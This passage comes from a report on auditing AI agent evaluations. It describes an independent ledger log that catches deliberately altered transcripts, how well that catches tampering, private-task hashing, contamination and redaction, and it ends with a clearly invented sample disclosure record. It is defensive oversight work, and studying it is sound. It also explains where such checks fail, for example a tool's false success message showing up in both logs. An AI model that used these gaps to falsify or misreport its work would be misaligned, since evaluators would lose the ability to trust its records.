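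The alterations were deliberate and hard to spot, so these rates don't measure how often an auditor would miss an accidental bug. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 with gaps or errors that would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

### A second log

A separate program kept the independent log, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger. The ledger records every request to the model, every reply, every process that starts and every file that changes. A script compares the ledger with the scaffold's record in both directions, so it can detect missing and invented entries.

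On the GPT-5.5 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the script detected 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Its check for missing entries flagged 15, all SWE-agent records that really were missing tool calls. On an earlier set of 115 records, the script detected 109 alterations and falsely flagged only one unaltered record, but the researchers had added exceptions after reading those records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, there were 37 false alarms.

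A second log can't reveal that a tool gave the model false information, because both logs will contain it. MedAgentBench's false success message would appear in both, so an auditor would need the record server's own log to see that no order arrived. Dai and colleagues created a similar case by changing a failing test's output before it reached the model or the record. The ledger exposed the change in all 11 affected runs because it also held the test process's exit code.

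None of the 16 open-source agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Until that changes, an evaluator can send model traffic through a small logging program and publish the number of replies in each log. The provider may also have copies of the model calls. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly.

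### Costs and partial disclosure

Publishing tasks, graders and successful transcripts can leak the answers into the training data of later models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends keeping some tasks private. It says the right amount is an open question, but that only withholding a large proportion can substantially reduce the risk. Canary strings, unique markers placed in published files, can help reveal that a model was trained on those files but can't prevent the training.

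If an agent does much better on the public tasks than on a randomly chosen private set, leaked answers are one possible reason. The private set has to be fairly large for this comparison, because with 40 tasks, one attempt at each and a success rate near 60%, the margin of error is about 15 points.

An evaluator can publish a hash of each private task before the first run. The hash should cover the instruction, environment, reference solution and grader, so that an auditor who later receives the files can confirm that nothing changed. If a file contains only a short answer, it needs a long random string added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash likely answers until one matched. Someone outside the team still has to inspect the task, because the hash doesn't show whether it works.

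That person can be a named auditor who agrees to keep the tasks private. ISED would give different information to the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer, and would restrict dangerous material, such as questions about weapons. Public evaluations can still use private test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. Outsiders can't check private tasks, so an independent auditor becomes more important.

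If the data is private, it is safest to build the tasks from synthetic records, as Dai and colleagues did for their eight recreated failures. If real transcripts contain names or passwords, the evaluator can replace each with a marker that gives the length of the missing text, so that readers don't mistake the deletion for a logging fault. Markers can still confuse automated readers. In *Hearsay*, placeholders for repeated text raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten points.

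Storage is a smaller problem for text. The ledger for the GPT-5.5 runs needed 1.08 times the space of the records it checked. As stored, it took 2.78 times the space because two scaffolds rewrote their whole file at every step. All the runs in Zhang and colleagues' test used 261 million tokens, or about a gigabyte at four characters per token. Screenshots from desktop agents take much more space, so an evaluator might publish a random sample and keep the rest for auditors.

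### An invented disclosure record

Everything in this example is invented, including the benchmark, the scaffold and the results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure how well Model M edits spreadsheets in the scaffold DeskAgent |
| Funding | DeskAgent's developer paid for the evaluation |
| Benchmark | SheetTasks 1.3, commit 4e1c9a7, with 160 public and 40 private tasks; hashes of the private tasks published on 2 September 2026 |
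| Model | Provider's version of 14 August 2026, temperature 1.0, three attempts per task, run on 7–9 September |
| Scaffold | DeskAgent 2.4.1, commit b83f02d, unchanged during the runs |
| Environment | Container digest in the data file; 2 processors; 4 GB of memory reserved and a kill limit of 12 GB; network access to the model provider only |
| Limits | 1,800 seconds and 60 turns per attempt; 16,000 tokens per reply; 200,000-token context window |
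| Prompts and tools | Every request in full, including tool definitions; requests for private tasks available to auditors only |
| Grader | Commit 7ac55e0; passes all 196 reference solutions and 2 of 196 empty submissions (tasks 61 and 112) |
| Excluded tasks | Public tasks 17, 58, 131 and 154, excluded before the runs because an input file was missing |
| Attempts | 588 in total: 359 passes, 193 fails after the agent finished, 24 fails at a limit, 12 lost to provider errors |
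| Success rate | 359 of 576 scored attempts, or 62.3% (95% interval 56.7 to 67.9, from resampling tasks) |
| Public and private tasks | 289 of 459 (63.0%) and 70 of 117 (59.8%) |
| Transcript check | Random sample of 30 passes and 30 fails, with two readers; 1 false pass and 3 false fails |
| Log comparison | 14,212 model replies in the independent log and 14,209 in the transcripts; each of the 3 missing replies contained two tool calls |
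| Transcripts and final files | 468 attempts public; 120 on private tasks available to two named auditors |
| Changes | 10 September: grader now accepts dates without leading zeros; rescoring all saved files turned 5 fails into passes and raised the success rate from 61.5% to 62.3% |
| Open problems | Tasks 88 and 143 may have contradictory instructions; the benchmark's issue tracker accepts further reports |

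A reader can use these entries to test the headline figure. Counting the 12 lost attempts as fails would lower the success rate to 61.1%. If the error rates in the transcript check held for all scored attempts, the corrected rate would be about 64.0%, though a sample of 60 leaves that estimate very uncertain. The next auditor could also follow up on the three missing replies by sending DeskAgent a reply with two tool calls and checking what it saves.
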